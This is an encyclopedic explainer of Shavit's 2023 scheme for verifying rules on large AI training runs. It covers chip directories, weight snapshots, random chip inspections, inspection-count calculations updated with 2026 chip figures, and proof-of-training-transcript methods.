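# Shavit's 2023 scheme for verifying rules on large AI training runs

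## The verification problem and the scheme in outline

Compute monitoring is a proposed way to enforce rules on artificial intelligence by monitoring the specialized chips that companies use to build it. Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, gave the idea a detailed early design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, published in March 2023 and revised that May. Shavit asks how a government could become confident that nobody had used a large number of these chips for training that the rules forbid, and how governments that distrust one another could gain the same confidence. Shavit describes the design as high-level, and parts of it depend on solving technical problems that were still unsolved when the paper appeared.

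The scheme concerns neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A computer first sets the weights to random values. Then, over many steps, it compares the network's output with a batch of data and adjusts the weights slightly. The whole computation is called a training run, and its size is the number of FLOPs, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, that it takes.

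The Chinchilla in the title of Shavit's paper is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reports that it has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb allows six FLOPs per weight per token, which gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Shavit lists 5.76 × 10²³, the budget that Chinchilla shared with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many weights. Chinchilla was trained on more text than Gopher and outperformed it on a large range of tests.

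### Why training looks alike from outside

When Shavit wrote, training the most advanced models took thousands of ML chips running for months. ML chips are data-center processors for AI with fast links to neighboring chips; the term excludes the graphics cards in home computers. That much equipment is hard to hide, but its use is easy to misdescribe. Shavit points out that a permitted run and a forbidden one can use the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. A data center might train a model to read X-rays one month and a model to break into computer networks the next, and a visitor would notice no change.

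Remote observation is of limited use for verifying rules on AI training. Ansari (2026) reviews the available methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Software that reads power draw, network traffic and chip activity has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Those results came from cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the workload. Electricity use alone is a less reliable sign, because climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modeling also need heavy computing, and Ansari found no published rate of false alarms. Even a perfect method of this kind would show only that training was under way, not whether it followed the rules, which is what Shavit's scheme is meant to verify.

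So far, laws have dealt with this difficulty by relying on developers to report their own figures. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly 17 times Chinchilla's total. A 2023 United States executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports above its own threshold. Ansari found no independent technical check on the figures companies supplied under either. Self-reporting may be enough for regulating a company that fears a fine, but a rival government is unlikely to accept it.

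### The Prover, the Verifier and the rules

In Shavit's scheme, the Prover is the company or state that trains models and must show that it kept the rules. The Verifier is the government or international body that checks. Shavit assumes that the Prover is a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. The Verifier therefore only has to make cheating likely to be detected, not impossible, so it can make occasional checks instead of watching constantly. The scheme is not designed for a state that no longer cares how it looks. Such a state can expel the inspectors, and the Verifier then learns that something is wrong but not what. Shavit leaves open which penalty should follow.

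The same roles fit two settings. In the domestic setting, a state checks companies on its own territory and can use courts and police to enforce the rules. In the international setting, states check each other. The Prover may command intelligence agencies and first-rate laboratories, while the Verifier has only the powers on the Prover's territory that a treaty grants. Secrecy also matters more here, because each side will suspect the inspectors of spying. Shavit wants a design that could work in the international setting, keep the Prover's models, data and methods confidential, and fit the way developers already train, which is hard to achieve all at once. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and concluded that the ones treaty verification needs most, including cryptographic proof of training, are also the least mature.

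Shavit takes no side on which rules governments should adopt, but the scheme requires each rule to concern something the Verifier can work out from a full record of the training run. This includes the number of FLOPs, the contents of the training data, and settings such as the share of training that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It also includes the finished model's score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, because the record contains copies of the model that the Verifier can have tested. In Shavit's example of a rule that combines several of these properties, a developer may not train a model beyond a score of Y on benchmark Z if the model has had more than X FLOPs of reinforcement learning for writing code.

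Such a combined rule makes finer distinctions than a limit on compute alone, which could not have distinguished Chinchilla from Gopher. But some plausible rules do not fit this form well. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a companion study to Shavit's, describes two possible rules. The first would require developers to stop training a large model once its skill at cyberattack reached a set level on an objective benchmark, and a training record would be enough to determine whether they had. The second would require certain safety measures in the training of any large model for autonomous weapons. A training record would show whether the developer had taken those measures, but not which models would end up in weapons.

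### The chain of guarantees

Inspectors can learn little about a chip's past work unless the chip has kept some record of it. Shavit therefore proposes that every ML chip carry firmware, low-level software that controls the chip, which occasionally saves a "weight snapshot", a copy of whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory. The developer, called the Prover, would also keep a training transcript containing the run's settings, its data in order, and its checkpoints, which are saved copies of all the weights at successive points. To protect trade secrets, the Prover at first hands over only hashes of these records. A hash is a short fingerprint that matches one piece of data without revealing it, so inspectors can detect whether the Prover later substitutes a different record.

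From these pieces Shavit assembles a chain of guarantees:

1. Anyone who wants to carry out a large forbidden run must use chips that the Verifier knows about, because a directory lists the owner of every ML chip.
2. Those chips occasionally record snapshots, and the Prover must report each snapshot together with the hashed transcript of the run that produced it.
3. If the Prover hides the records of every chip that took part, the Verifier will very probably find out, because it physically inspects a random sample of chips.
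4. If the Prover reports the snapshots but attaches a false transcript, a joint check of whether that training would really have produced those weights exposes the mismatch.
5. If the transcript is true and the run broke a rule, the Verifier can tell as much from the transcript.

A Prover that has carried out a forbidden run must either conceal it or explain it, and the Verifier will discover the run either way, provided all five links of the scheme hold. Without the directory, the Prover can train on chips that the Verifier does not know exist, while keeping accurate records for all the others. Without snapshots, the Verifier can count the chips but cannot tell what they computed. Without in-person inspection of the chips, the Prover can report only its permitted runs. Without a tested transcript, the Prover can give any explanation it likes for a snapshot. Finally, even a true transcript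 does not help if the rule depends on a fact that the transcript does not contain.

A strong check in one part of the scheme cannot make up for a weak check in another. Suppose the Verifier would catch a false transcript 99 times in 100 but a secret stock of chips only half the time. A covert adversary will then choose the secret chips and face a one-in-two chance of detection.

The Prover may also refuse to cooperate at any step. Shavit treats refusal as an indication of guilt, as financial auditors do, which is consistent with the assumption that the Prover wants above all to look compliant. The whole procedure is retrospective, so an inspector can use snapshots and transcripts to discover that a forbidden run took place, but not to stop one in progress.

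### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Governments have tried similar verification before. Shavit's introduction cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and commits states without nuclear weapons never to make them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that they comply. As Baker describes the process, states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors count, weigh and sample it. Inspectors also put seals on containers to reveal tampering, install cameras, and choose part of what they examine at random. Shavit's chip directory closely resembles these declarations, and the scheme's inspections resemble the IAEA's.

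Baker finds other similarities between the two fields. In both, peaceful and forbidden activities use the same equipment, which holds secrets even when its owner is following the rules. The rules have to bind companies as well as governments, and the verification system may have to withstand determined deception by a state.

The nuclear record also shows how the first link of the chain can fail. IAEA inspectors used to concentrate on the facilities that states had declared. Iraq exploited this by running a secret weapons program in buildings next to declared ones, and the world learned of it in 1991 only because Iraq had lost the Gulf War. Many states then gave the agency wider powers, including inspections at nearly any location. Baker knows of no major failure by the strengthened system, which is encouraging, but there were few known attempts to test it, and undiscovered violations would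 not appear in the record. The equivalent failure in Shavit's scheme would be a large group of chips missing from the directory, which even flawless checks on every listed chip would never reveal.

AI training differs from nuclear activity in other respects. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for weapons scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, but training leaves no such residue. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to establish what a computer calculated, and Baker found no nuclear equivalent of checks on software or on how hardware is used. The precedent therefore supports the scheme's physical counts and site visits, but it is no evidence that snapshots and transcripts would work. AI has the advantage that a few firms dominate the supply of advanced chips, while uranium and the plants that process it are more widely spread. Its disadvantage is that some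 of its dangers were still speculative when Baker wrote, whereas states negotiated nuclear inspections after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do.

Baker is cautiously optimistic, concluding that the remaining difficulties resemble ones that arms control has managed, provided that researchers develop private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware and governments start with a limited system that they can later extend. Most of the work left on Shavit's scheme is developing those hardware checks.

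Other writers doubt that the nuclear comparison is worth making. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on it and lists the usual objections: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private developers play a large part in it, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a precedent can be instructive even where it does not fit, and the Iraqi case supports this. Ansari borrows the IAEA's standard for seals, arguing that governance hardware need not defeat every attempt at tampering as long as tampering leaves evidence.

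### What the design leaves out

Shavit's scheme does not cover small-scale training. It would miss a forbidden run that needs only a handful of chips, or a brief round of further training that adapts a permitted model to a forbidden purpose. It also exempts personal computers. Shavit considers control over them unacceptable, and unnecessary because companies and governments buy nearly all the specialized chips. The scheme does not govern the copying or use of a finished model. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them, and in 2023 a few gaming cards could run even advanced models, so Shavit focuses on training, the one stage that is expensive and conspicuous. The scheme also excludes chips that manufacturers had already sold.

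These exclusions are acceptable only if the most dangerous models continue to require large-scale training on ML chips. Shavit states this premise and defends it in an appendix. According to Ansari, the main threats to any policy of this type include more efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites.

Early readers were interested but cautious. Baker thought that such verification might become technically feasible with more research. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, a 2023 magazine article by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, called Shavit's framework useful and drew on parts of it, but structured its argument differently. It also warned of unsolved research problems, cost and leaks of intellectual property. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mentioned the idea as one the European Union and the United States might take up, "technology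 permitting". According to MATS's biographical page, *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*, Shavit wrote a doctoral thesis on verifying claims about large-scale training, then joined OpenAI, first as a technical policy researcher and later on its national security policy team.

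## Weight snapshots and random chip inspections

We assume for now that every ML chip runs its intended firmware and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. In Shavit's scheme, the weight snapshots are then the Verifier's evidence of what each chip was computing weeks earlier.

### How a chip takes a snapshot

A large network has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory. Developers therefore split the weights into shards of millions or billions of numbers and put one shard on each chip. During training, each chip updates its shard after every step, so it always holds a current piece of the model. This piece identifies the run, because two different runs will not arrive at the same shard by chance. Even with every number rounded to a single bit, a shard of a million numbers has 2 to the power of a million possible values.

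At every clock cycle, the firmware has a very small chance of interrupting the chip. When it does, the chip freezes briefly and copies its shard to the host computer, the ordinary processor that directs the chip. The Prover keeps this copy in its own storage. The firmware also hashes the shard and stores the hash where the Prover cannot alter it, either in permanent memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to or on a server that the Verifier trusts. On-chip memory suits data centers cut off from outside networks. If a server is used, the chip signs the hash, sends it, and stays frozen until the server confirms receipt. The Verifier can later demand the shard matching any hash.

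The firmware has to take snapshots at random times. If it followed a schedule, the Prover could load harmless weights just before each snapshot and restore the real ones afterwards. Shavit also considers having a central server order each snapshot, which would allow fewer snapshots, but the Prover might then swap the weights before the order reaches the chip.

Snapshots also slow training down. The chips in a run work in step, so pausing one may hold up all the others. Shavit's example rate is 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days. In a run on 100,000 chips, that means 10,000 interruptions a day, one every 8.6 seconds. The Prover would lose about 1.2 percent of its training time if each interruption stopped the whole run for a tenth of a second, and almost 12 percent if each lasted a full second. Shavit expects Provers to accept a 1 percent overhead much more readily than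 20 percent, so the length of the pause matters, but the paper includes no measurement of it.

### What an inspector does

Chips could report their hashes over a network without physical inspection, and Shavit thinks this might deter most Provers. Inspection is meant for the rest, mainly states, which could defeat a chip's security but would probably leave visible damage.

The Verifier draws serial numbers at random from the chip-owner directory and asks to see those chips. It can send an inspector to the data center, or the Prover can ship the chips to a neutral site, which is practical because they usually sit in removable servers. Shipping also spares a secretive Prover from admitting foreign inspectors, and the Prover can take out storage drives first. The inspection has three steps:

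1. The inspector compares the chip's serial number with the one requested. A match shows that this is the right chip and that the Prover has not secretly sold it.
2. The inspector reads the snapshot hashes from the chip's log. The Verifier checks them against the training transcripts that the Prover has reported.
3. The inspector examines the logging mechanism, including the part that keeps out unapproved firmware, for signs of physical tampering.

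### How many chips to inspect

A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so the Verifier needs to find only one of the chips that took part. The number of inspections depends on these quantities:

- H is the size, in FLOPs, above which the rule applies.
- a is the number of FLOPs that one chip performs in a day.
- C is the number of chips the Prover owns.
- T is the number of days the Prover takes to perform H FLOPs.
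- Tm is the length of a monitoring period in days. The Verifier inspects a new random sample in each period.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day.
- p is the probability of detection that the Verifier wants.
- s is the number of chips the Verifier inspects in each monitoring period.

Snapshots from the first H FLOPs of a run cannot show a violation, because the Prover could have stopped there and stayed within the rule. A run that goes slightly past H leaves hardly any time for an incriminating snapshot. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H FLOPs, which include at least H FLOPs of work beyond the limit. A Verifier that wants this guarantee for runs of a particular size must set H at half that size. Shavit argues that missing a smaller violation may do limited harm, since models improve slowly as compute increases.

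To perform the H FLOPs in the forbidden part of the run within T days, the Prover needs at least H/(aT) chips, even if all of them work at full speed the whole time. A chip drawn at random from the Prover's stock of C chips therefore took part with probability at least H/(aTC). Real runs fall short of full speed, so they need more chips and are easier to catch.

The chip must also hold a snapshot. Since the interruptions are random and independent, the number in a monitoring period follows a Poisson distribution with mean f·Tm. The chance of no snapshot is e^(−f·Tm), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). One inspection thus succeeds with probability

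x = (H/(aTC)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tm)).

During the T days the Verifier completes T/Tm monitoring periods with s inspections in each, a total of sT/Tm. The chance that every inspection fails is (1 − x)^(sT/Tm), and the Verifier wants this to be at most 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives

(sT/Tm) · log(1 − x) ≤ log(1 − p).

Because log(1 − x) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · Tm/T.

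The main text of Shavit's paper gives this result, but the appendix that derives it prints the final inequality with its direction reversed, which would turn the minimum number of inspections into a maximum.

In an example where the Prover has 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading ML chip when Shavit wrote, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. If H is Chinchilla's 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, a training run of that size takes 6,667 chip-days, or 222 chips for 30 days. T and Tm are both 30 days, f is 0.1 and p is 0.9. A random chip took part in the run with probability 0.00222 and, if it did, holds a snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 0.95, so x is about 0.00211. The Verifier needs log(0.1)/log(1 − 0.00211), or about 1,090 inspections every 30 days. That is 13,300 inspections a year, equal to 13 percent of the Prover's chips.

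With these settings, the formula reduces to roughly 884 × aC/H inspections a year when x is small. The ratio aC/H is the number of threshold-sized runs that all the Prover's chips together could complete in one day, which is 15 in this example. The number of inspections is therefore roughly proportional to the Prover's total computing power and inversely proportional to the threshold run size.

Shavit lists the yearly inspections for three existing language models (GPT-3 is from OpenAI and PaLM from Google) and for three projected successors to Chinchilla with 280 billion, 1 trillion and 10 trillion weights:

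| Model | H (FLOPs) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | – | 58 |

For a Prover with only 1,000 chips, Shavit lists 132 inspections a year to catch a Chinchilla-sized run, but the exact formula gives about 118. The listed figures match an approximation that replaces log(1 − x) with −x, which overstates the number of inspections needed when a run occupies a large share of the chips. The 60 and 58 in the table are too high for the same reason, and the exact values are about 45 and 43.

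Several Provers might each lend a few chips to a shared run so that none of them looks suspicious alone. To address this, Shavit treats all the world's chips as one stock. In a future world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 inspections a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run the size of Chinchilla-280B within 30 days of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, about four per working day, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit expected inspectors to manage that rate, but nobody had tried it. The total also excludes the staff and computing needed to check the training transcripts.

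### The same calculation with 2026 figures

According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known training run produced xAI's model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, nearly 870 times Chinchilla's total. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the number of AI chips shipped by late 2025 at roughly 20 million. Some are slower than an H100 and some faster, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates their combined computing power at about 20 million H100s, so the H100's speed is a fair average. Perhaps the equivalent of 16 million H100s was actually running.

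To catch another run of Grok 4's size, the Verifier sets H at half that run's compute, or 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day, this takes 2.89 million chip-days, or about 96,500 chips for 30 days, which is 0.48 percent of 20 million chips. Multiplying that share by the 0.95 chance of a snapshot gives x = 0.00458, for which the formula requires about 500 inspections every 30 days, or 6,100 a year. At Shavit's rate per inspector, six inspectors could do all the inspections worldwide.

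Newer figures raise the number of inspections but don't change the overall conclusion much. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that major labs now use 8-bit numbers widely in training, and an H100 handles these about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in Shavit's calculation. Doubling a doubles the number of inspections. The stock of chips has also grown. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the largest sites hold the equivalent of 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of deployed AI compute. This implies a world total of about 44 million, though some of the sites counted are still under construction. Together, these changes bring the total to about 27,000 inspections a year, which would require 27 inspectors.

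Enforcing a lower limit would require many more inspections. With H at 10²⁵ FLOPs, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, the 2025 stock of chips would require about 153,000 inspections a year at 16-bit speed, and a stock of 44 million chips would require 336,000.

Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year covered by its *Data Insights*. As long as this continues, the largest runs will become easier to catch, but enforcing a limit fixed in FLOPs will take 2.6 times as many inspections each year as the year before. The growth rate for training runs is the less reliable figure, because Epoch AI has had limited data on closed models since early 2025.

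### Evading the sample with fewer or more chips

A Prover might train on a few chips for a very long time, hoping that none of them is sampled. If it stretches the run by a factor of k, it needs only 1/k as many chips, but the Verifier gets k times as many rounds of inspection, so the two effects nearly cancel. Shavit calculated the chance of detection for values of k up to 100 and for runs that would originally have used up to 20 percent of the Prover's chips, and it never fell by as much as 5 percent. In the worst of these cases, it fell from 90 percent to about 87, and the Prover would have to stretch a 30-day run to more than eight years.

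Detection falls further for runs outside that range. For a run that would have occupied half the Prover's chips, the same formula gives a drop in detection from 90 percent to 81 percent. The approximation in Shavit's table calls for just enough extra inspections in this case to keep detection at 90 percent, however long the Prover stretches the run.

The Prover could instead spread the run over so many chips, each used so briefly, that most never take a snapshot. Shavit proves that this cannot help the Prover. The total chip time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too, but they are spread across more chips. In the Chinchilla example, about 211 of 222 chips working for 30 days would have at least one snapshot, compared with about 576 of 2,222 chips working for three days.

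Cutting the snapshot rate f from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce interruptions tenfold, but a chip would have only a 26 percent chance of recording anything in 30 days, so the Verifier would need about 3.7 times as many inspections. That may be worthwhile for the very largest runs, since they need few inspections and are disrupted most by pauses.

### Finding the weights and recognizing training

All these calculations assume that a snapshot contains weights, but the firmware has no simple way to find them because different training programs keep them in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests that the chip could record the region that the Prover's program identifies as weights, along with a copy of the program. The Verifier could later compare this copy with the Prover's source code to check whether the program identified the weights correctly. The source code is secret, so this comparison would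 need a confidential procedure. A more invasive option is to let a chip run only programs that a server trusted by the Verifier has checked and signed in advance, much as Apple controls which apps run on an iPhone.

Telling training from other work is harder still. Inference, the running of a finished model, is the easiest case, because the model's weights are in memory and a chip can record them in the same way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, so an inspector sampling those chips would often find a model answering users. ML chips also run scientific programs such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these from training. For such programs, Shavit proposes either that the software that prepares them for the chip sign its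 output, or that every chip save occasional copies of its memory and code for later sorting.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that outside measurements such as power use could reliably sort these workloads when a state is trying to disguise them. They see more promise in restricting what the chips can do. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry the text that goes in and out of a finished model, but not the constant exchange of updates in a large training run. The Verifier would then not need to see any code, though it would need physical access to check the connections.

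Until one of these methods works, Shavit accepts that some chips must do without the snapshot firmware. He would also like to exempt chips for teaching and small research projects, where compliance would cost too much. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the Prover lets the Verifier monitor, and the Verifier has to press for a larger share over time. One percent of the 2025 stock is about 200,000 H100s, which could repeat the largest known training run in 29 days at full speed, or two months at half speed. A worldwide exemption of even 1 percent would therefore be safe only if the exempt chips could not work together.

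### Whether dangerous models need large training runs

The scheme assumes that the most dangerous models need large training runs, and Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that researchers disagreed sharply about this. Many advances had come from larger models and more data, and the leading companies were still buying more compute, which supported the assumption. However, developers could often reproduce a single narrow skill with far less compute.

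The companies still act as though scale matters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mostly through larger supercomputers, some of which now have more than 100,000 chips. This is good evidence that very large runs help produce the best models, but weaker evidence that a model must be among the best to be dangerous.

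Recent results on hacking count against that second idea. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI places the model's hacking ability six to seven months behind the best closed models. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute rises by a factor of about 2.2 to 2.6 in that time. A modest cut in H would have covered GLM 5.3 if it needed as much compute as the closed models it caught up with, but H would have to fall much further if its developer, Z.ai, matched them with a much smaller run.

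Better algorithms have the same effect, because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they halved it in a year when the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, the Verifier would need about five times as many inspections to catch models of the same ability. A limit on the size of single runs may also fail to cover much of the work behind such improvements. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Scher and Thiergart call algorithmic progress a core difficulty of verification and say the size of a training run is only sometimes a good proxy for risk.

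Shavit proposes lowering H gradually and, for the foreseeable future, relying on the most worrying models being the largest. Lowering H soon becomes expensive. With H at Chinchilla's level, the 2025 stock of chips would require about 2.65 million inspections a year and 2,650 inspectors. A Prover could also attempt a run of that size on older or consumer chips, which take no snapshots.

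## Checking that a training record is true

The inspection figures above are based on the assumption that a single snapshot can expose a forbidden run. However, the inspector finds only a hash on the chip. The Prover then supplies the matching weight shard and a training transcript to explain it, and the Verifier has to decide whether to believe the transcript.

The shard alone is useless to the Verifier, who does not know the rest of the weights or even how many other shards there are. But it is the nearly deterministic result of the run's settings, its data and their order, and its random seed, a number that fixes all the random choices in training. Shavit thinks it is plausible that constructing a second legitimate transcript leading to the same shard would be very hard for a Prover, and that tests could expose a fake transcript. If so, a Prover who must explain every snapshot has to reveal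 the real data, settings and final model. The Prover must do this for small runs too, because without a transcript the Verifier cannot tell whether a shard came from a small run or a large one.

### Why the Verifier cannot simply repeat the training

The obvious test, retraining the model from the transcript and comparing the results, would take as much computation as the original run and require the Prover to hand over its data, weights and methods. The results would not match exactly either, because chips introduce tiny numerical differences that accumulate over many steps until two copies of the same run diverge.

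Even a perfect match would not prove that the transcript is true, since the Prover might have constructed a false one that ends at the same shard. In Shavit's simplest example, the Prover claims that the snapshot shows the random starting weights, before any training.

### Proof-of-Learning

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and six colleagues published Proof-of-Learning, a method for settling who trained a model. It relies on the fact that only the real trainer has a full record of the training. As Shavit describes it, the check works as follows:

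1. The Prover hands over the settings, the data in order, and checkpoints saved every k steps: W₀, Wₖ, W₂ₖ and so on.
2. The Verifier checks that the starting weights W₀ look random.
3. The Verifier picks several pairs of adjacent checkpoints, Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊ₖ.
4. For each pair, the Verifier starts from Wᵢ and trains for k steps on the data listed in the transcript, which gives a new version, W′ᵢ₊ₖ.
5. The Verifier accepts the segment if ‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖₂ < ε.

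The expression on the left is the distance between the two sets of weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The tolerance ε has to be large enough that honest Provers pass despite hardware noise, which grows with k, but small enough that false records fail.

The method saves money only if the Verifier retrains few segments. If a record has 1,000 segments and 100 are false, retraining 22 at random gives a 90 percent chance of checking at least one false segment. If only one is false, the Verifier must retrain 900 for the same chance. Jia and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb for choosing segments, but later papers showed that forged transcripts can evade it.

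### Proof-of-Training-Transcript

Proof-of-Learning protects against an outsider who has the finished model and the unordered data and wants to spend less than the original training cost. The Prover in Shavit's scheme is harder to defend against because it carried out the training and can start from the true transcript when making a false one. It may also be willing to pay double the cost of a forbidden run to disguise that run.

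Shavit calls this harder problem Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A solution gives the Prover a procedure for training and reporting, and the Verifier a procedure for checking. The Verifier must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, for some small δ₁. A transcript counts as false if its data or settings differ from the true ones by at least a set amount. The solution is "J-efficient" if the check takes no longer than J. It is "F-hard" if no method running in less than time F can turn the true transcript into a false one that the Verifier accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂. The aim is to make J small and F so large that cheating is impractical.

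Shavit gives no value for δ₂, though the strength of the guarantee depends on it. If δ₂ were 0.1, a protocol could count as F-hard even if it accepted some false transcript 85 percent of the time. Deterring a covert adversary would require a δ₂ much closer to 1.

Shavit left the problem unsolved but suggested two restrictions on how the Prover trains. The first, seeded initialization, would require the Prover to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a publicly known random-number generator. This would prevent a Prover from reporting one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting where the last ended, because trained weights would almost certainly not match the output of any short seed.

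The other restriction is that the Prover must commit to the settings and data in advance. The chip's firmware records a hash of both at the start of a run. The Prover does not yet know what weights the run will produce or when the chip will take a snapshot, so it cannot prepare a false transcript that ends at the right shard.

The Verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its detection methods. The Prover then has to commit to a transcript without knowing how the Verifier will examine it.

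### The first experiments

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) turned these ideas into working tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They addressed the narrower problem of verifying the data but not the settings, and assumed that the Verifier could see the whole transcript.

Their first tool is a random seed that depends on the data. The Prover hashes every data point d₁ to dₐ, joins the hashes end to end, adds a 32-bit number r of its own choice, and hashes the result:

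s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

The seed s determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. The Verifier can recompute it from the hashes alone. Changing a single bit of one document changes the seed and produces an unrelated order, so if a Prover later substitutes another dataset, the new order will not fit the checkpoints.

Checking whether the checkpoints fit the order requires another tool, the memorization test. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this as

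M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d),

where W is a checkpoint and loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts. In a true record, M rises for a segment's data at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then gradually declines. Invented checkpoints do not show this pattern.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model with 124 million weights, which the researchers trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models whose makers released the exact order of the training data. The effect appeared in both and was stronger in larger models, although it weakened near the end of training. The largest Pythia model they tested had a billion weights, one-seventieth as many as Chinchilla.

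The test can also estimate how much of the declared data the Prover skipped. The Verifier measures how much M rises for each data point during a segment and finds the level that a tenth of the held-out points fall below. If the Prover had skipped all the declared data, about a tenth of it would fall below that level too. If only 2 percent does, the Prover skipped at most about a fifth of the declared data.

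Each kind of false record that the researchers considered had a corresponding check:

| False record | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Specially chosen starting weights or artificial data | The seed computed from the data |
| Two runs joined together and reported as one | An unusually large change in the weights, and no memory of earlier data |
| Artificial checkpoints | The memorization test |
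| Less training data than declared | The memorization test, then retraining to confirm |
| More training data than declared | Retraining the segment |

With a 1 percent sample of the data, the new tests use 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training. That figure excludes retraining, the only check in the table that detects undeclared extra data. A Prover hiding a forbidden run would often have such data to conceal, so the total compute needed for verification depends heavily on how many segments need retraining.

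In the GPT-2 experiments, adding 50 percent more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5 percent more in computer code, moved the weights suspiciously far, so the Verifier could tell which segment to check. A modest addition confined to a few segments would escape detection, and so would small direct changes to the weights. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers). These gaps matter little for a limit on total FLOPs but could matter a great deal for a ban on particular data.

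### The reinforcement learning problem

In reinforcement learning, a model's own attempts at a task become training data. Nobody can hash that data before the run begins, so neither advance commitment nor the data-dependent seed works. Choi and colleagues can handle data that arrives in large batches by computing a new seed for each batch, but they state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. The Verifier could still retrain a segment from recorded attempts. This would show that the recorded data leads from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the Prover used it in the original run.

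The gap affects Shavit's example of a combined rule, which depends on how much reinforcement learning a model has had for writing code. To enforce the rule, the Verifier would need reliable records of this kind of training, for which these defenses fail.

### Recording and replaying individual steps

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer produce evidence during the run. Each time training updates the weights, software adds an entry to a signed log that nobody can alter later without detection. The entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the update. The software also repeats a random sample of updates, 1 percent in the main tests, and compares the results. At that rate, replay alone has a 1 percent chance of catching a single false update and a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of about 230.

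Hashing all the weights at every update would be slow, so the software first reduces each matrix of weights to a much smaller set of weighted sums and hashes those. Liu and Sharma prove that a change that leaves all these sums unchanged almost certainly alters many weights, which makes small, targeted edits hard to hide.

The tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The system detected undeclared additions of data almost every time once the amount was large enough to poison a model, whereas the 2023 memorization test did not detect additions reliably. When the model was split across chips, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory. That delay is close to the 20 percent overhead that Shavit expected Provers to resist.

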